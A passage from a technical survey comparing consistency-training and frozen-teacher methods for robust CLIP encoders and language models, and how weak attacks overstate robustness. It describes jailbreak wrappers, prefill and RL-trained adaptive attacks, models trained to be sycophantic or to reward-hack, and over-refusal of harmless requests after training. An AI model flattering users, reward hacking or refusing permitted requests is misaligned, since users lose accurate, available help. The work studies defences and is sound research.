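But LORE's encoder also gets more training than the FARE baseline, which matches it only in epochs and learning rate. LORE updates its encoder five times per batch, and in Khodabandeh and colleagues' tests, three or five updates per batch gave LORE better clean and robust accuracy than one. Their batches were also large, with 448 images on each GPU, compared with 128 in total in FARE's original recipe. Over the same number of epochs, their FARE baseline therefore made at most about two-sevenths as many updates as the original recipe would.

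Schlarmann and colleagues' own results with ViT-B/32 suggest that this handicapped the baseline. For training at 1/255, the scores compare as follows:

| Encoder | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE, trained by Schlarmann and colleagues | 60.5% | 20.1% | 2.9% |
| FARE, trained by Khodabandeh and colleagues | 60.0% | 17.0% | 1.8% |
| LORE | 60.5% | 20.8% | 3.0% |

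Both groups averaged over 13 datasets, and their scores for the original CLIP differ by 0.1 points. At this budget, LORE has almost no advantage over FARE trained with its original recipe. LORE may still help at 8/255 and 10/255, where its lead is largest and the early drop is most severe, but a fair test would give FARE as many updates as LORE.

### Training curves and cost

In the ImageNet-100 runs, LORE kept clean accuracy high and fairly steady, even at a budget of 10/255. At larger budgets, its clean embeddings still moved further from the originals at first, then gradually came back within the limit as training continued. FARE's embeddings had no such limit and stayed more widely spread.

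The multiplier network adds little training time. Fifty iterations took 551 seconds with it and 533 with a single shared multiplier, a difference of about 3%. The repeated encoder updates should add more. FARE needs ten passes forward and back through the encoder for the attack and one for the update, or 11 in all. LORE needs ten for the attack and two for each of five updates, one for the clean images and one for the attacked ones, or 20 in all. Khodabandeh and colleagues nonetheless describe the measured increase in time from extra updates as slight.

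Whether LORE or FARE is faster in elapsed time depends on the encoder. ViT-B/32 took 68 minutes with LORE and 86 with FARE to reach 20% accuracy on ImageNet under PGD at 2/255. ConvNeXt-B took 63 minutes with LORE and 40 with FARE to reach 35% on ImageNet-100.

### Starting with weaker attacks

Clean accuracy falls because the student is attacked at full strength before it has any defense, so a developer can also start with weaker attacks. Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tune without attacks for the first epochs, then raise the attack budget linearly and hold it at its final value for the last epochs. They compared this schedule with a constant budget of 4/255 for six pretrained models on five datasets.

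The schedule raised clean accuracy in all 30 cases. The largest gains came where training at a constant budget had failed outright. A CLIP encoder fine-tuned to recognise car models went from 4.9% to 86.7% on clean images and from 3.0% to 58.6% under attack. Where training at a constant budget already worked, the schedule sometimes lowered robust accuracy, which fell in nine of the 30 cases overall. On dog breeds, a ConvNeXt gained 9.5 points of clean accuracy and lost 5.3 points under attack.

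These models were trained on labels, without a teacher. The same schedule could be added to FARE without changing its loss. This would be a useful baseline for LORE because it would show how much of the early drop in clean accuracy a gentler start can prevent without a constraint.

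## Matching a language model's behaviour on clean prompts

A language model can also fail because its prompt contains material that should not affect its answer. It may refuse a dangerous request but comply when the user presents the request as part of a story, which is one form of jailbreak. It may answer a question correctly but give a wrong answer when the user favours that answer, which is called sycophancy. In both cases the model already behaves well on the plain prompt, without the added material. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the model's behaviour on the plain prompt x as the target for its behaviour on the wrapped prompt x̃, which includes that material. The plain and wrapped prompts correspond to the clean and attacked images.

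### Copying the original model's answers

The output version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from earlier work by James Chua and colleagues. It works as follows:

1. Write each training prompt in a plain and a wrapped version.
2. Before training starts, have the original model answer the plain version, and store its answer y.
3. Train the student, which starts from the same weights, to give the answer y to the wrapped version.

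The loss on one pair is ordinary cross-entropy, summed over the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the stored answer:

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde{x}, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x).$$

The reference is the model with its original weights θ₀, because the answers stay fixed during training. Averaged over many sampled answers, this loss equals the KL divergence from the original model's answers on x to the student's on x̃, plus a constant. BCT therefore distills from a frozen clean model, using sampled answers instead of full probabilities.

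For sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in which the user states a preference for a wrong option. For jailbreaks, they kept only harmful requests that the original model refused when asked plainly but answered when the request was wrapped in a jailbreak prompt, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. They trained the student on each example once.

### Copying the original model's activations

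Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, applies the idea of latent matching to a language model. It uses the residual stream, the vector that the network carries for each token from layer to layer. With h for that vector at token t and layer l, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\left\|h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde{x}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x)\right\|_2^2\right].$$

The reference is again the original weights, and no gradient passes through it. The average covers all layers but only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. If the wrapped prompt is "I'm fairly sure it's Lyon. What is the capital of France?", ACT compares the vectors for the question. These differ between the two prompts because, in the wrapped one, attention has carried information from the opening sentence into them. When Irpan and colleagues tried to match all token positions, the model's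 behaviour became unstable. The restriction is a drawback when a jailbreak adds text at the end, because the shared ending can then shrink to a single end-of-prompt token.

Before training anything, the researchers tested whether matching activations could work. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, on wrapped questions and overwrote its activations at every layer with those from the plain versions. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the intervention. Overwriting a single layer raised the rate to 65%. ACT later brought the same model to 64%, about two-fifths of the improvement from overwriting every layer.

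### A fixed set of wrapped prompts

The main difference from the image methods is that no attack searches for the current student's weaknesses during training. Irpan and colleagues prepared all the wrapped prompts in advance, and for jailbreaks they chose ones that had fooled the original model. The prompts don't get harder as the student learns to resist them. Training therefore takes little compute, but it gives no reason to expect the student to resist an attacker who adapts to it.

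Text also differs from images in that the wrapped versions of a prompt don't include the plain prompt, whereas an image's perturbation box includes the clean image. Neither BCT nor ACT trains the student on the plain prompt, so whether it keeps its old behaviour there depends on how the training generalises.

### Sycophancy, jailbreaks and harmless requests

Irpan and colleagues tested both methods on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model from 2025. In the sycophancy test, a user suggests wrong answers to questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They measured general ability with the unmodified exam.

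| Model | Resists suggestion, original | ACT | BCT | MMLU, original | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 58.6% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |

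BCT and ACT reduce sycophancy by a similar amount on the Gemma models, with little or no loss of general ability. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already the least sycophantic, BCT helps slightly and ACT makes no clear difference.

The answers should come from the original model, because training on another model's answers can make the student less capable. Irpan and colleagues also trained the student on stored answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. This lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's MMLU score from 90.3% to 66.4%. Using the original model's answers instead avoided 95% of that loss. The benefit was much smaller for the other models, at most nine points.

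The jailbreak results show a larger drawback. The table averages the attack success rate on two sets of wrapped harmful requests and the answer rate on two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Model | Attack success, original | ACT | BCT | Harmless requests answered, original | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8% | 19.4% | 9.5% | 82.5% | 81.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9% | 19.1% | 10.5% | 83.9% | 85.4% | 81.3% |
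| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 57.8% | 27.0% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0% | 47.5% | 14.7% | 95.1% | 97.1% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5% | 38.1% | 5.7% | 93.8% | 88.3% | 75.5% |

BCT stops far more jailbreaks than ACT, but on Gemini 2.5 Flash it also makes the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. The training data probably explain this. The stored answers in the sycophancy data are ordinary answers to ordinary questions, but those in the jailbreak data are all refusals, so a student that refused anything resembling a harmful request would also score well. Irpan and colleagues deliberately left out examples of harmless requests, which developers normally include, and they expect that adding them would reduce the problem. The harmless sets contain only 191 requests in all, so differences of a few points could be chance, but the drop in harmless requests answered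 by Gemini 2.5 Flash is too large to be.

Here the original model's own answers had no clear advantage over an older model's. With refusals from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the student let through 12.6% of attacks but answered 85.1% of harmless requests. Jailbreak training with BCT may also have reduced general ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 85.4% on MMLU after this training, about five points below the original model's score in the sycophancy experiment, though the two tests may not be comparable. The two larger Gemma 3 models showed no such drop, scoring 65.9% (4B) and 82.7% (27B).

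ACT and BCT seem to change the model in different ways. On Gemma 3 4B, BCT increased the distance between activations that ACT is designed to reduce, and ACT barely reduced BCT's loss. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash with both gave an attack success rate of 6.6%, and the model answered 75.7% of harmless requests. These results are almost the same as with BCT alone, possibly because ACT's loss has a weight of only 0.0001 and BCT's loss may have dominated training.

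### On-policy consistency training

BCT shows the student only the answers that the original model gave. If the student starts to answer a wrapped prompt differently, its training contains nothing about how to continue. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the student write its own answers instead. At each step of on-policy consistency training (OPCT), the student answers the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model, which sees the plain prompt, scores that answer token by token:

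$$\delta_t = \log p_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde{x}, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}).$$

Training reduces the average of δ, which is the KL divergence in the opposite order from BCT's. Suppose the student begins its reply to a jailbreak with "Sure" 60% of the time and with "I", the start of a refusal, 30% of the time. Given the plain request, the original model begins with "Sure" 2% of the time and with "I" 90% of the time. Then δ is 3.4 for "Sure" and −1.1 for "I", and training makes "Sure" less likely and "I" more likely. The correction may be weaker later in a reply, because once a reply has begun with "Sure", the original model may also favour continuing it.

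OPCT keeps the student's answers up to date, but its set of wrapped prompts is fixed. Han and colleagues used adaptive attacks only for testing. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended model, then gave each attacker up to 40 attempts at each of 83 harmful requests it had not trained on. The next table also gives accuracy on GPQA (difficult science questions), MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and IFEval (following explicit instructions).

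| Model | Training | Fixed attacks succeed | Adaptive attacks succeed | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 31.6% | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | BCT | 0.0% | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | OPCT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 37.8% | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | BCT | 4.1% | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
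| Qwen3-8B | OPCT | 0.0% | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Original | 36.2% | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | BCT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OPCT | 1.1% | 0.0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

The paper's abstract, introduction and main text each give a different figure for BCT under adaptive attack. The figures here come from the paper's detailed results.

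BCT and OPCT perform about equally against fixed attacks, but the adaptive attacker succeeds against BCT on both Qwen models and almost never against OPCT. BCT's perfect score on gpt-oss-20b means little because the BCT-trained model has largely stopped answering questions of any kind. It scores 3.5% on GPQA, where guessing among four options would get 25%.

Models trained with OPCT also lose ability, despite the paper's title. On Qwen3-8B, OPCT avoids about half of BCT's loss on GPQA and almost none of it on MATH-500, where accuracy still falls by more than 21 points. On gpt-oss-20b, it avoids over 90% of BCT's loss on both tests, but the trained model's IFEval score is still 12 points below the original model's.

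Some of BCT's poor results may come from how Han and colleagues trained it. They used ten times OPCT's learning rate and between five and nine passes over 100 harmful requests, whereas Irpan and colleagues used one pass over a larger set. A lower learning rate and fewer passes might have preserved more of the model's ability, though perhaps with less resistance to attacks. OPCT is much slower than BCT because the student has to write new answers throughout training. Training three jailbreak models took about 16 hours with OPCT and less than half an hour with BCT.

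The sycophancy experiment used over 14,000 pairs and a single pass for both methods, which makes the comparison fairer. Averaged over three models, the rate at which the model chose the user's wrong answer fell from 15.4% to 11.2% with BCT and to 8.1% with OPCT. BCT still lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on the three ability tests by 15 to 35 points, while OPCT kept them within about seven points of the original scores.

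Han and colleagues also reversed the roles of the prompts, giving the frozen model a relevant safety fact that the student didn't see. For example, when a user asks for a toddler's snack with whole cherry tomatoes, the student should learn to mention the choking hazard unprompted. OPCT did better than training on stored answers with two of three models and about equally well with the third. But it made Llama 3.1 8B slightly worse at handling harmless questions on the same topics.

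### Which part of the network to match

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah et al., 2026) compares BCT and ACT with two new methods that match targets inside the network. MLPCT uses cosine distance to match the activations in the MLP blocks, which process each token's vector separately. AttCT uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, to match the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The reference for both is the original model. The student is the original model plus a small set of trainable weights called a LoRA adapter, so switching the adapter off restores the original without a second copy.

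The table averages results over five models for sycophancy and jailbreaks, and over two for prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply. The sycophancy column shows how much of the user's influence remains, with the original model at 100%. The prefill column shows how much the attack increases compliance.

| Target | Sycophancy remaining | Jailbreaks succeed | Effect of prefill attacks |
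|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 100% | 35% | 44 points |
| Answers (BCT) | 78% | 36% | 0 points |
| Residual stream (ACT) | 4% | – | 65 points |
| MLP activations (MLPCT) | 19% | 37% | 0 points, with BCT added |
| Attention weights (AttCT) | 2% | 27% | 41 points |

One table in the paper gives jailbreak figures for ACT, but another lists that test as not run, so the cell is blank.

Training on any of the three internal targets nearly eliminates this form of sycophancy and keeps MMLU scores within two points of the original. BCT, which worked about as well as ACT for Irpan and colleagues, does little here. It also has no effect on jailbreaks, although it reduced attack success by tens of points in both earlier papers. Gautam and colleagues trained for jailbreaks on only 65 to 175 filtered requests per model and for 500 steps, so BCT may have had too little training. AttCT raised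 jailbreak success from 6% to 27% on Qwen3-4B, which refused nearly everything before training, but its average across models doesn't show this.

The gains on sycophancy are also narrow. On a separate test in which the user reveals personal views, an unbiased model would agree with the user 50% of the time. The original models agreed 90% of the time, and the trained ones 78% to 84%.

Matching activations on the prompt can't train a model to resist prefill attacks, which add words after the prompt. A transformer processes text from left to right, so the added words can't affect the prompt's activations. The activations that ACT, MLPCT and AttCT compare are therefore identical with and without the attack, and the loss provides no useful signal. BCT compares outputs after the point where the attack begins, and it removes the attack's effect completely.

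Internal matching fails for a related reason in long conversations. Most of the conversation has no counterpart in the plain prompt, so there are few clean activations to match. Gautam and colleagues had a simulated user reject every answer from Gemma 3 27B for 20 turns, after which 62% of its replies to everyday prompts expressed strong distress. BCT reduced that share to zero, while the three internal methods raised it to between 85% and 90%. The effect of this BCT training on jailbreaks is unclear, because the paper reports a change from 0.49 to 0.87 on the same harmful requests but labels it as attack success in one table and as refusals in another.

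Matching at every layer usually worked best. MLPCT removed 87% of Gemma 3 4B's sycophancy when it used all layers and 80% when it used only the last quarter. In Irpan and colleagues' test on Gemma 2 2B, training only the second half of the network lowered resistance to wrong suggestions from 64% to 60%. AttCT was an exception and did slightly better with the last quarter alone.

Gautam and colleagues also measured the average change that each method made to the activations of Gemma 3 4B. The changes from the three internal methods pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.75 to 0.79 at a middle layer, while the change from BCT was nearly unrelated to them. This agrees with Irpan and colleagues' finding that training with either ACT or BCT barely reduces the other's loss. Combining methods gave no benefit in this study either, although different solutions might be expected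 to complement each other.

### When the reference has the fault

All these methods assume that the model behaves well on plain prompts. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when it doesn't. They trained faults into open-weight models and measured how often the faults appeared before and after consistency training. Their experiments covered 108 such models and seven consistency methods, including ACT and BCT.

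Their reference also differs because it seems to use the current weights and so to change as the student trains. The appendix describes running the current model on the plain prompt at each step, without passing gradients through it, and mentions no frozen copy. Their BCT also matches the model's token probabilities on the shared part of the two prompts instead of matching a stored answer.

| Fault trained into the model | Change with ACT | Change with BCT |
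|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow harmful training) | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Relying on a misleading pattern in the data | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

Each figure averages 20 runs. ACT increased sycophancy in nearly all of its runs. The evidence that BCT increased sycophancy is weaker, since sycophancy fell in seven of its 20 runs.

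Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to the starting model. An ordinary assistant is rarely sycophantic on clean prompts, so training a student to match its answers to those prompts spreads good behaviour. If the starting model is systematically sycophantic, even its answers to clean prompts are faulty, and the student learns to repeat them. Africa and Mani's comparison of Llama models supports this explanation. Across methods, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in models without prior instruction tuning and lowered it by only 0.2 points in instruction-tuned ones.

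Inheritance can't be the whole explanation. In the paper's printed example pair for sycophancy, the plain prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and contains no opinion for the model to agree with. The reference model also had the fault in the reward-hacking experiments, yet consistency training greatly reduced it. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy is a stable habit that survives changes of wording, while reward hacking takes many forms and is easily disrupted. When an 8B and a 70B model answered the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much on reward hacking as on sycophancy. Emergent misalignment may have a simpler explanation. The faulty models had learned from prompts in which the user asks for risky advice, and the plain versions omit that request, so the models may have answered them better.

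Freezing the reference would not remove an inherited fault, because the frozen copy would have the same fault. It would stop the reference from getting worse during training, but Africa and Mani did not compare a frozen reference with one that changes during training. They did find that consistency training had the side effect of making models comply more with harmful requests, a fault they had not trained in. On a compliance test scored from 0 to 1, the average rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and the score increased in 489 of 494 runs.

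Gautam and colleagues showed that a flawed model can still be a useful reference if its answers to clean prompts are good. They fine-tuned three models on harmful advice, using a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that described the bad behaviour. Without that prompt the models behaved almost normally, but with it they gave misaligned answers 29% to 40% of the time. They then used BCT to train each model, with the prompt present, on the answers it had given without it. One pass over fewer than 200 training pairs reduced the misaligned answers to nearly zero. The effect extended to reworded versions of the prompt, although a general instruction to be malicious could still bring back some of the bad behaviour.

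## How much accuracy survives stronger attacks

*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) points out that any attack gives only an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy. If a model classifies 55% of images correctly under PGD, a better attack may still make it misclassify some of those. Clean accuracy doesn't have this uncertainty. A student that keeps more clean accuracy than its rivals and looks equally robust under PGD may therefore have a weakness that PGD missed.

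### How a weak attack makes a model look robust

PGD follows a gradient towards an error, and large logits can reduce that gradient to zero. If a dog picture has logits of (3, 5, −2) for cat, dog and truck, multiplying them by 100 leaves the predicted label unchanged but lowers the probability of "cat" from 12% to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The cross-entropy gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point. This kind of gradient masking made LTD's student look robust at a temperature of 15. AutoAttack's loss based on ratios of logit differences avoids the problem, because the dog's lead over the cat divided by its lead over the truck is 2/7 at either scale.

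Following the gradient can also fail when the loss has many small peaks around the clean image, because PGD climbs the nearest one and may stop before it reaches an error. Mosbach and colleagues found such loss surfaces in models trained with logit squeezing, which penalises large logits and uses no attacks. They attacked handwritten digits with a budget of 76.5 on the 0 to 255 scale.

| PGD attack | Logit squeezing | Adversarial training |
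|---|---|---|
| 40 steps of size 2.55 | 70.6% | 95.2% |
| 200 steps of size 50 | 39.0% | 92.7% |
| 200 steps of size 50, 10,000 restarts | 5.0% | 88.0% |

For some images, PGD succeeded only from a lucky starting point. An attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs did not reveal the weakness either, leaving the logit-squeezing model with 54.1% accuracy. Surviving a gradient-free attack therefore does not prove robustness.

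### The precedent of adversarial logit pairing

Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow proposed adversarial logit pairing in 2018. It matches a model's logits on an attacked image to its logits on the clean one:

$$L_{CE}\left(f_\theta(x), y\right) + \lambda\, d\left(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x+\delta)\right).$$

Kannan and colleagues used the model's own clean output as the reference, as in TRADES, rather than a frozen model's. Against targeted attacks, which are designed to produce one particular wrong label, they reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet at 16/255, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training.

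Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) broke the released model with ordinary PGD in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, the model classified 0.6% of images correctly and gave the attacker's chosen label for 98.6%. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The originally reported accuracy came from a different, unreleased model.

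Engstrom and colleagues trace the failure partly to the training objective. The label loss above is computed on clean images instead of the attacked images used in adversarial training. The training attacks were also targeted, so they did not maximize the loss within the box. The resulting loss surface was bumpier around some images, and PGD still succeeded but needed more steps.

Mosbach and colleagues then tested logit pairing together with full adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, pairing seemed to raise robust accuracy from 16.0% to 19.0% under ten-step PGD. Under a stronger attack with 400 larger steps and 100 restarts, accuracy was 6.4% with pairing and 6.7% without it. On handwritten digits, pairing likewise seemed to add 1.4 points under the weaker attack but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points under the stronger one. Pairing did help when only half of each training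 batch was attacked, raising accuracy under the strong CIFAR-10 attack from 7.3% to 10.5%.

Part of the explanation may be the scale of the logits. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) factors a common scale γ out of the logits, so a pairing term that uses squared distance is proportional to γ². Suppose an image of a dog has logits (3, 5, −2) when clean and (4, 2, 0) when attacked. Halving all six numbers cuts the pairing term by three quarters, but the model still labels the attacked image "cat".

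A frozen teacher removes this shortcut, because a student that has matched the teacher's logits can't shrink them without increasing the loss. In LBGAT, the guide and the student could in principle shrink their logits together, but the guide's label loss discourages this. Pairing is not necessarily harmful, since Al-Najjar and colleagues included a pairing term alongside their frozen targets and their student still did well under AutoAttack.

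### LBGAT and TRADES under three attacks

Cui and colleagues tested LBGAT and TRADES with 20-step PGD, with PGD using the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) loss, and with AutoAttack. The C&W loss compares the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class instead of using probabilities. All the models are WideResNet-34-10s, and the perturbation budget is 0.031, or about 8/255. β is the weight of the TRADES term.

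| Dataset and training | Clean | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% | 50.93% | 48.11% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.98% | 52.64% |
| CIFAR-10, LBGAT, β = 0 | 88.22% | 57.55% | 56.38% | 52.86% |
| CIFAR-10, LBGAT, β = 6 | 81.98% | 57.78% | 55.53% | 53.14% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES, β = 1 | 62.37% | 25.31% | 24.53% | 22.24% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES, β = 6 | 56.50% | 30.93% | 28.43% | 26.87% |
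| CIFAR-100, LBGAT, β = 0 | 70.03% | 33.01% | 31.14% | 27.05% |
| CIFAR-100, LBGAT, β = 6 | 60.43% | 35.50% | 31.50% | 29.34% |

When AutoAttack replaces PGD, LBGAT with β = 0 loses 4.7 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 6.0 on CIFAR-100, while TRADES with β = 6 loses about 4 on each. LBGAT's lead therefore shrinks from 0.9 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and from 2.1 to 0.2 on CIFAR-100, which leaves little support for the claim that the guide also makes the student more robust than TRADES.

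The claim about clean accuracy holds up well. At equal robustness under AutoAttack, LBGAT is 3.3 points more accurate than TRADES on clean CIFAR-10 images and 13.5 points more accurate on CIFAR-100. Lowering β to 1 gives TRADES about the same clean accuracy as LBGAT on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 4.8 points lower than LBGAT's. On CIFAR-100, LBGAT is more accurate than TRADES with β = 1 both on clean images and under AutoAttack.

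The C&W loss accounts for only a small part of LBGAT's drop. The rest must come from AutoAttack's other features, such as its adaptive step size or the way it targets nine wrong classes in turn. Doubling the network's width raised LBGAT's accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.6 to 1.3 points.

Cui and colleagues also tested with perturbations computed on other models. On CIFAR-100, with an undefended network as the source, their best LBGAT model scored 12.8 points above TRADES. That is close to LBGAT's lead on clean images, so these perturbations probably reduced accuracy only slightly, and the test mostly measured clean accuracy.

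### PGD and AutoAttack on the CLIP students

PMG-AFT loses far more accuracy than LBGAT in its original test, but so does every other encoder in that test. The table compares it with two later tests, from *Finetune Like You Pretrain* and the AGFT paper by Cui and colleagues. All three tests use ViT-B/32 at 1/255. Each cell gives average accuracy under PGD, then under AutoAttack.

| Encoder | Wang and colleagues | *Finetune Like You Pretrain* | Cui and colleagues |
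|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 17.38% / 1.74% | 3.06% / 0.05% | 6.24% / – |
| TeCoA | 26.96% / 10.33% | 33.77% / 32.17% | 38.51% / 37.01% |
| PMG-AFT | 31.95% / 17.91% | 35.85% / 33.89% | 41.66% / 40.09% |
| FARE | – | 21.92% / 20.97% | – |
| AGFT | – | – | 46.57% / 42.81% |

AutoAttack results confirm that the original PGD test was weak and its accuracy figures were far too high. On PCAM, the PGD test lowered the undefended CLIP's accuracy only from 53.40% to 51.61%, while AutoAttack lowered it to 0.16%. PMG-AFT still beat TeCoA under AutoAttack, and its lead grew from 5.0 to 7.6 points.

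Too few steps can't be the whole reason, because *Finetune Like You Pretrain* also used ten steps and got within two points of AutoAttack for TeCoA and PMG-AFT. Another possible reason is that the PGD formula Wang and colleagues print moves each pixel by a multiple of the gradient, not of the gradient's sign. The formula may be shorthand, but if the code does the same, a small gradient would use only a small part of the budget. This would also have weakened the training examples, which could help explain why both students do so much worse under AutoAttack here than in the later studies. Those studies also trained on ImageNet instead of the smaller Tiny ImageNet.

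AGFT's accuracy is 3.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, a drop more than twice as large as PMG-AFT's in the same study. The C&W attack alone lowers AGFT's accuracy to 43.06%, so most of the drop comes from the choice of loss. AGFT's softened targets are a likely cause. Its average confidence on clean images is 24%, compared with 54% for TeCoA. When many wrong classes have some probability, an attack can increase the cross-entropy by raising all of them slightly without any one overtaking the correct class. The C&W loss instead concentrates on the wrong class closest to overtaking it. AGFT still clearly outperforms PMG-AFT under AutoAttack, though its lead falls from 4.9 points to 2.7.

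The two later studies disagree about TGA-ZSR, which also uses a frozen CLIP and matches maps of where the encoder attends in an image. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* reports 37.93% accuracy under PGD, 38.24% under C&W and 0.07% under AutoAttack. Cui and colleagues report 39.90% under AutoAttack at the same budget. The accuracy of TeCoA and PMG-AFT barely drops under AutoAttack in either study, so neither evaluation seems generally faulty. The studies may have used different TGA-ZSR encoders, or one result may be an error. TGA-ZSR's robustness is unknown until someone runs AutoAttack on both encoders.

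### Outside tests of FARE

FARE's robustness depends heavily on who trains it. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* reports that FARE recovers 76% of the clean accuracy that TeCoA loses but is 11.2 points less robust than TeCoA under AutoAttack. Schlarmann and colleagues found the two equally robust at 1/255 with the same architecture.

Other groups also found a much smaller deficit for FARE under attack. In the SAFT paper, Zhang and colleagues trained on ImageNet and tested with 100-step PGD at 1/255. FARE averaged 58.29% on clean images and 30.86% under attack, compared with 54.99% and 32.78% for PMG-AFT. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* reports average accuracy under AutoAttack of 37.18% for FARE, 37.62% for TeCoA and 38.09% for PMG-AFT.

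The number of attack steps used in training may explain the outlier. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* used two PGD steps for every method, whereas FARE's recipe uses ten. When training starts, FARE's distance has no gradient at the clean image, so the first of two steps may achieve little. TeCoA's cross-entropy has a useful gradient from the start.

### Larger budgets

Few of these encoders keep much accuracy at 4/255. The table also includes results from *Diversifying Counterattacks* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which compares a test-time defence with fine-tuned encoders. Those encoders were trained on Tiny ImageNet, while the others in the table were trained on ImageNet.

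| Study | Training budget | Test budget | Attack | TeCoA | PMG-AFT | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Finetune Like You Pretrain* | 1/255 | 2/255 | AutoAttack | 16.57% | 17.00% | – |
| *Finetune Like You Pretrain* | 1/255 | 4/255 | AutoAttack | 2.49% | 2.26% | – |
| Cui and colleagues | 2/255 | 2/255 | AutoAttack | 25.14% | 30.61% | – |
| Cui and colleagues | 4/255 | 4/255 | AutoAttack | 13.22% | 5.18% | – |
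| Jiang and colleagues | 1/255 | 4/255 | PGD | 6.48% | 7.05% | 1.53% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 4/255 | 4/255 | PGD | 10.15% | 10.95% | 3.78% |

PMG-AFT's advantage over TeCoA does not reliably extend to 4/255. When Cui and colleagues trained both at that budget, PMG-AFT was less accurate than TeCoA on clean images as well (34.58% against 38.20%), so its share recovered was negative. This fits the concern about showing attacked images to the teacher, since larger perturbations should fool the frozen CLIP more often. AGFT, whose teacher sees clean images, reached 49.47% on clean images and 21.25% under AutoAttack at the same budget. However, PMG-AFT did not collapse in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, so the training recipe must matter too.

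The advantage also depends on the architecture. Cui and colleagues repeated the 1/255 experiment with RN50×4, a convolutional version of CLIP, and both frozen-teacher methods, PMG-AFT and AGFT, had lower clean accuracy than TeCoA. TeCoA scored 52.04% on clean images and 28.88% under AutoAttack. PMG-AFT scored 49.23% and 28.18%, and AGFT scored 51.23% and 30.56%, so only AGFT was more robust than TeCoA.

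In Jiang and colleagues' tests, FARE again has the best clean accuracy and the worst robustness. After training at 4/255, it scores 46.23% on clean images, compared with 37.58% for PMG-AFT and 35.57% for TeCoA. Its accuracy under attack is 3.78%, far below the 21.9% that Schlarmann and colleagues measured at the same budget with a ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet. Jiang and colleagues trained on Tiny ImageNet, which is a more likely cause of such a large gap than the somewhat different test datasets.

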